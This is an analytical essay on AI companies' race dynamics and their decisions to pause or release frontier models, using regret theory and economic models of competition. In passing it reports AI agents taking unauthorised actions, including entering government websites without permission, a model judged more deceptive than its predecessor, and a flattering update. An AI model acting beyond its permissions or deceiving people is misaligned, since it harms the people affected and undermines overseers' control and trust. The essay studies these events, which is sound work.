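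Nobody knows what share of the gains would go to a company that reached AGI second. In ordinary AI products, second place has been worth a lot, as Google showed by catching up with ChatGPT. Being first could be a much greater advantage for a company whose AI speeds up its own research, since an early lead might then grow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a further reason to wait, showing that firms may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

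#### If the harm is not equal

D cancels only if the leader and the follower lose equally in a catastrophe. They would in human extinction, but not in a smaller accident, after which the company responsible faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. With the figures above, a player would rather follow if the leader lost over 350 more than the follower in a failure. Tan suggests legal liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize as ways to end the race.

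The term also does not cancel when waiting changes the danger. Suppose holding back gives safety research more time, so that whoever eventually deploys has a 90% chance of a safe result instead of 80%. The follower's expected loss falls from 200 to 100, which is less than the leader's 130, so waiting is better. Any chance of safety above 87% would be enough to reverse the decision.

Waiting can increase the danger if the rival is careless. Suppose a player thinks her own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and her rival's only 70%. Following has an expected value of −300, and leading is better by 170. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, leading is better by 270. Tan calls the additional incentive a "saviour premium". The players who worry most about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, and two players can each believe the other is the careless one.

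Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of destroying everyone, won't stop the race. Events in 2026 partly support his prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after their agents acted beyond their permissions, but resumed most of it within weeks.

#### A model in which danger does restrain the companies

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. They model two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. When the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and this risk tends to grow with the gap.

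If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies instead follow a stable pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. When both companies are at the safety line, they advance no faster than safety does. If one gets ahead, it eventually stops and waits for the other company or for safety to catch up. If the risk is in between, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

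The two papers differ mainly over what a pause achieves. In Tan's paper, the rival deploys anyway, so a company that waits loses the prize and still suffers any catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader keeps the danger from growing by stopping, and its rival may then find it profitable to stop too. An executive who thinks her company's pause will make no difference makes the same assumption as Tan, and she will expect to regret pausing.

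### Why warnings may not help

A company might plan to continue training until it has clear evidence of danger, and then act. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines this plan. In its model, two AI companies each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

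The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which both companies tolerate too much risk before acting because they fear losing their position in the race. The thresholds from the previous section illustrate how this could happen. An executive who went by expected value would accept a risk of up to 9.1% with no rival close and up to 28.6% when a rival was about to take her customers. Suppose both companies' systems now indicate a 20% risk. Each continues because it would lose those customers if it stopped alone. If both started the safety project together, neither would lose customers to the other, so the 9.1% threshold would apply and both would think the project worthwhile.

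Sharing evidence of a danger may not persuade a rival to pause, because the company gains if its warning slows the rival, and the rival therefore has reason to suspect exaggeration. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. If the company always warns when the danger is real but also warns half the time when it isn't, a warning raises the probability only to about 18%, and the rival continues. If the rival can check most of the evidence, so that false warnings get through only 5% of the time, a warning raises the probability to about 69%. The paper also concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently. A company that selects its most alarming evidence to make a warning sound more severe can become less trusted.

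A warning can backfire even when the rival fully believes it, because a company that proves its model has a dangerous ability also proves that it knows how to build such a model. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the rival sometimes responds by bringing forward its next investment in research. Paying companies to report dangers produces more warnings, but in part of the paper's model it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached its Critical level, competitors learned how dangerous Astra could be and how far OpenAI had got.

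### More competitors

Two companies might avoid some of these problems by watching each other closely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the race changes as more companies join. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, companies with more competitors put a larger share of their resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

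Each company's chance of winning also falls. In the example below, AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe, and every company loses 50 if there is a catastrophe, including any that have dropped out. The probabilities of catastrophe are invented, but they rise with the number of companies, as in the paper.

| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if a company races | Expected value if it drops out |
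|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +40 | −5 |
| 5 | 25% | +2.5 | −12.5 |
| 8 | 40% | −12.5 | −20 |

With eight companies, all of them expect to lose from the race but stay in it. The last column assumes that if one company leaves, the others remain just as dangerous. The companies continue "because other firms are racing", as Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company that will suffer from the catastrophe anyway might as well try to win. This is the same logic as Tan's, but here it depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, they gain from reaching AGI.

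The model gives more reason for hope if one company acts first. If that company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may also support regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each. If so, Amodei and Altman could sincerely want common rules while continuing to race without them.

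Gan's estimates suggest that one company's restraint would have a limited effect. In his main scenario, a full-speed race among three companies carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule chosen to serve their joint interest, the period of rapid progress would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. But if only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partly, and much of the reduction in risk would be lost. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6%.

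The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The ranking of the policies is more useful than the figures. Gan also estimates how much of the haste comes from competition for the prize and how much from ignoring harm to other companies. He removes the two causes in both possible orders and averages the results. Competition for the prize explains 44% to 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on the assumed danger.

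### A pause that everyone can check

Each of the 2026 pauses was a single company's decision. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Hassabis and Amodei's answers in January describe a different game, in which each would stop if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that companies have this preference when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits.

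The difference affects what an agreement has to do. Suppose each of two companies would lose 200 in a catastrophe, lose 40 by being left behind and gain 30 by getting ahead. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if neither company pauses, 25% if only one does and 5% if both do.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | −10 | −90 |
| Company continues | −20 | −60 |

The company does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by continuing if its rival continues. An executive who goes by expected value pauses if she thinks the rival is at least 75% likely to pause. A regret-averse executive, with the same Q as before, needs to be about 84% sure, because the regret of pausing alone is three times as large as the regret of missing a joint pause. An executive who uses minimax regret continues even if she is 99% sure that the rival will pause.

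Verification helps by ruling out the case these executives dread, in which the rival keeps training (the right-hand column). If the company can see that its rival has stopped, every decision rule recommends a pause, because the company cannot lose its place to that rival. It could still regret delaying its products or missing a chance to overtake the rival, but those regrets are smaller than the regret of being left behind.

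If getting ahead were worth 50 instead of 30, the company would gain by continuing while its rival paused, and the game would be a true prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the rival would then not help, because each company would want to cheat. Fast monitoring could still be enough. A company caught cheating a fifth of the way through the planned pause would gain perhaps a fifth of the advantage before its rival restarted. Both companies would then be racing, and the cheater would get about −50, instead of the 0 it would get if its rival stayed paused or the −10 it would get by keeping the agreement.

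Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their internal models can do until they deploy them, because the longer a cheater can keep its progress secret, the bigger the lead it can build. Poor monitoring can also lead to what economists call a war of attrition, in which each company would be willing to stop but keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

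#### What the companies would have to see

Companies that pause together need to agree on what they will stop. The four pauses of 2026 covered different stages of training, and a company that promised only to stop pretraining could switch its computers to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models. It could also use an unreleased model to speed up research. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could see most of this, but they would have to check how the company was using its computers as well as whether its models were safe, and other companies would have to believe their reports.

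Voluntary access is a weak basis for that trust, because a company can withdraw it. ITPro reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra in the same period. Whatever Anthropic's reason was, a rival that relied on the institute to confirm a pause would have learned nothing from it about Anthropic's newest model.

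Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits may make each model safer, but a company can't learn from them whether its rivals have slowed down.

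Inspectors could partly check from the outside whether rivals have paused, because training a leading model takes very large clusters of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring such clusters, but warns that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of cluster they monitor by a factor of three each year to keep the same assurance. After two years they would be looking for clusters a ninth as large, which are easier to hide. For this reason, the proposal also restricts some research on algorithms.

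The agreement would have to include every company close enough to take the lead. If the American companies paused together, they would no longer fear one another, but Bessent's objection about China would remain. Going by Amodei's figures, they could probably pause briefly and stay ahead, since a joint delay of six weeks would use up only part of a lead of several months. A longer pause would require China's agreement or some way to slow Chinese developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that pausing can be in a country's own interest, but that the leading country can do so from a position of strength, while the one behind may be tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

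A joint pause would also keep the companies in their current positions, which would favor the leader. Critics have warned that government limits could protect the leading firms from competition. A company in fourth place might regret a perfectly verified pause more than the leader would, because it would lose its chance to catch up.

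## Whether regret explains what companies did

Dread of causing harm, a calculation, a lawyer's advice or a late delivery of chips could each explain Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next model. Nearly every hold and pause in 2025 and 2026 is similarly ambiguous, so the decision alone is weak evidence of the reason for it. But different reasons should result in different dates, costs and documents.

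### Five explanations and what they predict

The table compares anticipated regret with four other explanations. An "ordinary weighing" means choosing by expected value, without giving large gaps extra weight. The rows present each explanation as if it were the only one, which is rarely true.

| Explanation | Timing | Cost the company accepts | Use inside the company during a hold | Private and public statements | Once a rival ships |
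|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated regret | Holds follow a recent accident, releases follow a recent defeat | Sometimes more than the expected harm justifies | Continues, unless executives can picture an accident there | Executives talk in both about how the choice will look later | The hold ends quickly if executives mainly dreaded going first |
| Ordinary weighing of costs and benefits | Changes when a rival's launch changes the estimates | No more than the harm it expects to prevent | Continues where it is worth the risk | Much the same estimates in both | The hold shortens if the rival's model does the same harm |
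| Fear of lawsuits or regulators | Follows lawsuits, hearings and new rules | Up to the expected fines and damages | Continues, because outsiders rarely see it | Legal advice in private, safety in public | Depends on whether the rival gets into trouble |
| Shortage of computing power | Follows deliveries of chips | Little, since it could not have served the customers | Continues, using some of the scarce chips | Capacity in private, safety in public | The hold lasts until the chips arrive |
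| Wish to look responsible before a share sale | Comes close to a filing or a meeting with investors | Small and well publicised | Continues quietly | Image in private, safety in public | The hold ends if it starts to hurt sales |

A company's internal use of a model is poor evidence for any one of the five explanations, because it can continue under all of them. For example, OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra to its own staff weeks before the launch. Private statements would best distinguish the explanations, but outsiders seldom see them.

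Release dates are easy to find, but it is also easy to read too much into them. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, within a few hours of OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI shipped Astra two days later. The timing suggests that OpenAI ended a hold because a rival had launched a model, but at the launch rate estimated earlier, about one in fifteen launches would come within two days after a rival's by chance.

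### Google and Bard

Google had kept its chatbot from the general public, but it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Running costs may have been one reason it held back earlier. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google launched Bard on a smaller version of its LaMDA model, which it said needed much less computing power. But Google could have built a smaller version earlier, so costs don't explain the timing.

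Fear of the authorities explains the timing even less well. The US Justice Department filed a second antitrust suit against Google in January 2023, which, if anything, should have slowed the company down.

The remaining explanations are regret and an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. Some evidence about them comes from before Bard's release. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google's reviewers had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on AI governance, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

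If Bloomberg's account is right, the reviewers were at least as worried about the model as before. But releasing it had become more valuable because customers were trying ChatGPT. An embarrassing answer would probably also have done Google less harm, since the public had shown that it would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. On those facts, an executive who went by expected value could well have released Bard, and regret may only have made the company hurry. Sergey Brin said in 2025 that Google had been too scared to show people its chatbots. His remark is evidence of experienced regret, but it doesn't show what anyone at Google anticipated in 2022.

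### Was Mythos short of computing power?

Anthropic says it held Mythos back because the safeguards against hacking were not ready and defenders needed time to repair their software. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, however, OpenAI told its investors in the spring of 2026 that it believed Anthropic lacked the computing power to train and deploy a model of that size. The *Financial Times* also reported that capacity was the constraint. The newspaper's report is independent evidence only if its sources did not get the idea from OpenAI.

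OpenAI's claim was partly wrong, because Anthropic had already trained Mythos. Its point about deployment is plausible, since serving fifty partners takes far fewer chips than serving the public. But OpenAI was explaining a competitor's lead to its investors, and a shortage at Anthropic made OpenAI's heavy spending on chips look wise. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, a weaker source, treats the shortage as one of several theories. Under that theory, large new deals for computing power could have made the June release possible.

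The June release is a partial test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Mythos and the public version, Fable 5, are the same underlying model. The safeguards send some risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If most requests had gone to Opus, Anthropic could have opened the service without many more chips. But at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic could therefore run a model of this size for the general public by June 9, though nobody outside the company knows when it became able to.

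The date the necessary chips arrived matters for Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic sacrificed much of its lead. If they arrived in mid-May, the company could not have sold the model widely before then, so caution delayed wide sales by less than a month, not four. If they arrived in March, caution delayed them by about three months.

Anthropic's choice of early users fits its own account better. If the company had only been short of chips, it would have given access to whoever paid most. Instead, it gave access to organisations that could repair software, and on June 2 it expanded the programme to about 150 of them, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Still, the early partners included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple, which any company would like to have as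 customers.

Both accounts are probably true to some extent, and they support each other. A company that can't yet serve the public gives up little by being careful, so it has less reason to anticipate regret at being beaten by a competitor. Anticipated regret at causing harm may have influenced the decision to hold back Mythos, but it isn't needed to explain that decision. Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, and an executive who only multiplied the possible damage by its probability would very likely have held it back too.

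### Share sales and publicity

Anthropic filed draft papers for a share sale on June 1, 2026, a week after it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which called for a coordinated slowdown. Fudan University argues that the report's evidence of danger was also evidence of Anthropic's technical lead. To show how quickly AI might start to improve itself, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. An investor could read either figure as a reason to buy shares. Sam Altman had already described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

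The share sale explains the timing of that call better than it explains the Mythos hold. Anthropic announced the hold in April, almost two months before the filing, and ended it eight days after the filing. (The Next Web says in one place that the release came four days before the filing, but its timeline contradicts this.) If Anthropic had held the model back to look careful until its shares were on sale, it would have held it longer.

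Companies prepare share sales for months, and releasing the best model on the market also impresses investors, so Anthropic could have had the sale in mind in both April and June. But if holding the model and releasing it would both have helped the sale, the sale can't explain why Anthropic held it in April and released it in June.

The company also took some positions that were expensive if their only purpose was publicity. It said that its dispute with the US Defense Department would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Fudan University treats the dispute as part of the company's brand as well. The dispute could be both a matter of principle and part of the brand, since a principled position can lose a company one customer and win it others.

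### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra does not look like planned publicity. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) recounts that the company confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. But OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the newspaper an interview, so the company did cooperate. The timing was also convenient for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the next day, AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI had also followed Anthropic in filing for a share sale. However, because the model was planned for October, OpenAI needed to decide in late September anyway.

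OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zeff, the company expected its next models to be even more capable. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) reports that the replacement scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra fell between the two, the hold delayed only part of that improvement.

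OpenAI had not revived the dropped model when GPT-6.2 came out, although the competition was strong. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an independent index that week, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Close rivals therefore didn't push OpenAI into releasing a model it had judged unsafe. OpenAI also cut Astra's price by 20% with the new version, which a company short of computing power would be unlikely to do.

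Fear of regulators and anticipated regret both fit the record fairly well, since OpenAI's agents had just entered government websites without permission. But those incidents were also evidence about how the agents behave, and someone weighing costs and benefits would have raised their estimate of the risk. OpenAI also had a model that was more deceptive than the one already on sale, and it expected to have better ones. So regret could have made the decision easier without changing it.

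### Could a safety pause hide a failed training run?

Some people suspected a less admirable reason for OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some internet users wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for training that had gone badly. Others called the announcement marketing, or asked what evidence outsiders would ever see that the safety work was finished.

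The suspicion is reasonable because training sometimes fails. A model may stop improving, or get worse at one task as it gets better at another, and engineers then have to go back to an earlier version. A failed run and a safety pause look alike from outside because in both cases the company delays the model and then makes a promise.

There is good evidence that the safety problem was real. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during its tests. That doesn't prove that the problem caused OpenAI's pause.

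OpenAI's finances offer evidence both for and against regret as an explanation. Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was over $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed. A company in that position has little to gain from publicizing a delay, but it has a strong motive to describe a failure as something more respectable.

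Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra's release on September 3 fit that prediction, but a failed training run would have produced the same pattern. Training logs would be better evidence, because after a pure safety pause a company can usually continue from the version at which it stopped. Even the logs could be misread, because a safety fault in the training itself, like the faulty environments that Anthropic repaired in April, can also force engineers to return to an earlier version, as a failed run can.

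### How far to believe executives

OpenAI's delayed open-weight model shows that a single statement may prove little about why a company held back a model. Business Today's *OpenAI delays release of open-source AI model* (2025) reported that Altman postponed it in June 2025 because researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July he postponed it again for safety tests. Both reasons may have been true, but someone who read only one of the statements would attribute either all of the delay or none of it to caution, depending on which one they read.

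Statements made long after a decision deserve less weight than statements made at the time. In October 2026, eight months after Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, Amodei described what the company had lost by delaying Mythos. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that he was answering Nathan Calvin, whose nine complaints included a $500 billion order for computing power and a secret team designing chips. Amodei was therefore choosing examples to answer an accusation. The dates he gave can be checked and are probably right, but his estimate of the lost lead is not easy to check, and he had a stake in it.

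Calvin suggested that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have taken them as proof of greed. Swapping the companies is a useful test of praise as well as blame. A reader who believes Amodei when he says a delay was costly can ask whether she would believe Altman if he said the same, and on what evidence.

When Anthropic dropped its original commitment in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company had doubted whether it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". This is good evidence that competition influenced the change, because Kaplan said it at the time and an admission that invites criticism is more credible. It isn't evidence of regret in particular, because a purely calculating person could also worry about competitors.

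Even honest statements would give a distorted picture, because people mostly hear about dramatic decisions. Suppose regret determines 10 out of 100 release decisions. If half of those 10 become public, but only 5% of the other 90 do, regret explains roughly half of the decisions outsiders hear about. They would conclude that it determines half of all decisions, rather than a tenth.

#### Better sources

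Court cases have made some private emails public. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far ahead Google was in AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. The email became public in 2024 through the US antitrust case against Google. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that AI was almost certainly coming, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first.

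These emails are the clearest private evidence that fear of being beaten has influenced AI companies, and both predate the decision. But they concern investing in AI or founding a laboratory, not releasing a finished model. Scott also estimated in his email that Microsoft was several years behind, which might have made the investment look sensible even to someone who wasn't worried.

Board members could describe how a company weighed a release only if the board took part in the decision. Helen Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board's minutes can't show what anyone expected to regret about releasing it.

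Companies' own reviews of their mistakes can be more useful. For example, OpenAI's explanation of the flattering update shows which warnings managers had before the launch, although the company chose what to include. System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, have the advantage of a fixed date. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 includes a section on internal deployment. But system cards report test results and rarely describe the argument that followed.

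A share prospectus could help settle the question about Mythos. Investors can sue a company for misleading statements in a prospectus, so executives have to describe limits on computing power more carefully there than in a social media post.

### Evidence that would separate regret from expected value

Chip shortages and fear of lawsuits leave records that a court or a journalist might find. Anticipated regret is much harder to tell apart from an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits, because both respond to the same facts. The most useful record would be an estimate of the risk and the stakes, written before the decision.

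One such estimate would not be enough to show regret aversion. Suppose a memo puts the risk of serious harm at 5%. In the earlier example of a reserve threshold, someone who goes by expected value accepts a risk of up to 9.1%, so holding the model back at 5% suggests regret aversion. But someone who goes by expected value would also hold it back if she privately thought the loss would be 200 instead of 100, because her threshold would then be 10/210, or 4.8%.

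A series of decisions could distinguish regret aversion from a heavy weighting of harm. If the gain from releasing a model quadruples, the highest odds of harm that an executive accepts also quadruple under expected value, however heavily she weighs harm. With the regret-averse Q used earlier, they increase eightfold. Researchers with a dozen comparable decisions could look for that difference, but they would still have to rule out the tendency to overweight small probabilities, which can look like regret aversion. OpenAI published no probability of harm for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't use the decisions about those models for this test.

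Researchers could also study whether a company's decision depends on what it expects to learn about the option it rejects. In the gambling experiments, people chose differently when they knew they would see the result of the one they turned down. Suppose a laboratory agreed to examine every model a company had dropped and to tell the executives privately, years later, whether it would have done serious damage. An executive who went by expected value would ignore the arrangement, because the news would come too late to guide any decision. A regret-averse executive might choose differently, because she would look forward to learning that she had been right to hold back a dangerous model and dread learning that she had held back a safe one for nothing. The results would have to stay private, because fear of blame could produce the same change.

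The outside evaluators who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 could make a rough version of this test possible if they also examined models the company dropped. If OpenAI then began to hold back models more often, or less often, at the same estimated risk, regret would be a good candidate explanation. But evaluators also find new dangers, so researchers would need OpenAI's risk estimates from before and after the evaluators arrived.

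## When regret-weighted choices agree with expected value

A regret-averse executive and one who goes by expected value often make the same choice, which is one reason outsiders can't tell them apart. Three conditions together guarantee that a regret-weighted choice also has the highest expected value for the public. First, the executive weights each gap between outcomes in proportion to its size, so Q is linear. Second, her probabilities are right, or as good as the evidence allows. Third, her company's gains and losses are in the same ratio as the public's. The company's stakes can be smaller, since a company that collects a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm has the same break-even risk as the public.

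Choices can also agree when these conditions fail. In the reserve threshold example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the executive who goes by expected value accepts a risk of up to 9.1% and the regret-averse one up to 3.1%. Both release at a risk of 2%, and both wait at 15%. They disagree only between the two thresholds. At a risk just above 3.1%, the regret-averse executive forgoes a release with an expected value of about 6.6. If the possible gain and loss were equal, the two would never disagree, because both would release whenever the model was more likely to be safe than not.

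### Rare events with very large gaps

The two rules differ most over unlikely events with very large consequences. The table shows three possible accidents with the same expected damage, with regret weighted by Q(x) = x^1.5.

| Chance of the accident | Damage | Weight in expected value | Weight in the regret sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 112 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 354 |

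Each time the accident becomes ten times rarer and ten times worse, its weight in the regret sum roughly triples. The same is true of a rare gain, such as keeping a market from a rival in Case 2.

A disaster ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad, for instance if hospitals can cope with fifty patients but not five hundred. This justifies entering a larger figure for the damage rather than adding extra weight through a curved Q, which would also inflate a gap in the company's sales.

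### Harm that other people bear

Suppose the company collects the full gain of 10 but would pay for only a quarter of the harm, so it would lose 25 in an accident instead of 100. By its own expected value, it releases at any risk below 10/35, or 28.6%, while the public's break-even risk is still 9.1%.

With regret aversion, the gain counts as 31.6 and the company's loss as 125, so the threshold falls to 31.6/156.6, or 20.2%. The executive's bias moves her towards the public's threshold of 9.1%, because the accident is still the larger gap, but it moves her less than halfway. To reach 9.1%, she would need an exponent of about 2.5, well above the 1.67 that best fitted the pooled answers of the Rotterdam students.

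Regret aversion helps the public here only because it offsets another error, and a larger prize for being first can remove the benefit. In the next table, the extra prize is sales taken from rivals, so the public gains nothing from it and the public's threshold stays at 9.1%.

| Company's gain from releasing early | Company's threshold by expected value | Company's threshold with regret aversion |
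|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6% | 20.2% |
| 14 | 35.9% | 29.5% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40 | 61.5% | 66.9% |

Raising the prize from 10 to about 14 cancels the whole improvement. Once the prize exceeds the company's share of the harm, regret aversion makes the company more reckless than it would be if it simply calculated its own interests.

Making the company pay for all the harm would make a regret-averse executive too cautious. Her threshold would drop to 3.1%, and the public would lose some releases worth having. With a prize of 10, her threshold would match the public's if the company paid for about 46% of the harm. No court could set liability that precisely, and the right share would be different for an executive with a different Q.

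The company's losses also exclude harm to people not yet born. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

 

### What nobody finds out

People expect less regret over outcomes they will never find out about, so they give some real harms too little weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of daily deaths at 170,000. Suppose a new model would help doctors save one in a thousand of these people. A three-month delay would then lead to about 15,000 more deaths, but nobody could tell which people had died because of it. An accident that killed a hundred people would have identifiable victims and would probably lead to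 an inquiry.

The company's own losses from a delay are much easier to see than patients' losses, so an executive may feel strong pressure to release for the sake of sales and almost none for the sake of patients.

Extinction is an extreme case because it leaves nobody to regret anything. The earlier illustration of regret and rejoicing can show the effect of both omissions. In that illustration, a gap of 10 counts as 14, and a gap of 100 counts as 165, of which 60 is the regret of having chosen wrongly.

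| What the executive expects | Weight of the gain of 10 | Weight of the loss of 100 | Highest risk she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret or rejoicing (expected value) | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| To learn about both the gain and the harm | 14 | 165 | 7.8% |
| Never to learn what people lost by waiting | 10 | 165 | 5.7% |
| That nobody will survive the harm | 14 | 105 | 11.8% |

In the last row she no longer counts the 60 units of regret, but she keeps the 5 units of rejoicing she would feel if she waited and later learned that the model would have been fatal. This makes her more willing to risk extinction than an accident she considers equally bad, because she would live to regret the accident. Few people would defend that choice. Most people who fear extinction dread the deaths themselves, which are already counted in the 100.

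### Should a decision-maker ignore regret?

Economists disagree about whether people should follow regret theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite several authors, including the theory's inventors, who defended it as a guide to good decisions, and note that others reject it because it permits circular preferences.

The argument for ignoring regret has four premises:

1. People should judge a decision by its possible consequences and how likely they are.
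2. Expected value already counts everything a person loses by choosing the worse option.
3. The feeling of regret changes neither the consequences nor their probabilities.
4. Giving large gaps extra weight leads to cycles, and to choices that depend on options nobody takes.

If all four are true, an executive who gives regret extra weight counts the same loss twice and gets a worse decision in return.

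Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, argued that regret matters because it is painful, and so is itself a consequence of the choice. On this view, someone who pays to avoid regret is no more irrational than someone who pays for a painkiller. The argument is good for a person investing her own savings but much weaker for an executive, because other people bear the loss when she avoids regret. Suppose one unit in Case 1 is worth $10 million. By waiting, she gives up $9 million in expected value, mainly to spare herself a 5% chance of severe regret. She is then treating that regret as about as bad as losing $180 million, which is hard to justify to shareholders or to the people who would have used the model.

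Expected value counts every loss only if the list of outcomes is complete. An executive may feel a dread that her figures don't explain, then realise that nobody included the loss of public trust after an accident. She should then add that outcome, estimate its probability and recalculate. If the dread remains when the list is complete, she has no further reason to act on it. She is also more likely to feel dread about a vivid accident than about thousands of patients who wait a little longer for treatment, so dread is an uneven guide to what is missing.

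Judging a decision by its expected value requires credible probabilities. Manski considers a planner with two options, each better in a different one of two possible states, who has no basis for saying how likely either state is. No calculation can tell her which option is best, so she can only look for a reasonable rule for choosing. Manski considers minimax regret one such rule, and a planner with no feelings could use it. Critics object that options nobody takes can change which option the rule recommends, but this objection has less force when the alternative is to make up the probabilities.

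Loomes and Sugden showed that a person can have cyclic preferences without others being able to drain their money. This removes the most dramatic consequence of cycles, but it doesn't show that the preferences are sensible.

These replies justify using regret to check a list of outcomes, or as a fallback when probabilities are missing. They give an executive little reason to let her own future feelings outweigh harm or benefit to strangers. Consistent with this view, Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest using measurements of regret to separate it from the rest of a person's preferences. If an adviser knew that an executive's Q was x^1.5 and that the highest risk she would accept in the example was 3.1%, he could calculate that she would accept up to 9.1% without regret aversion.

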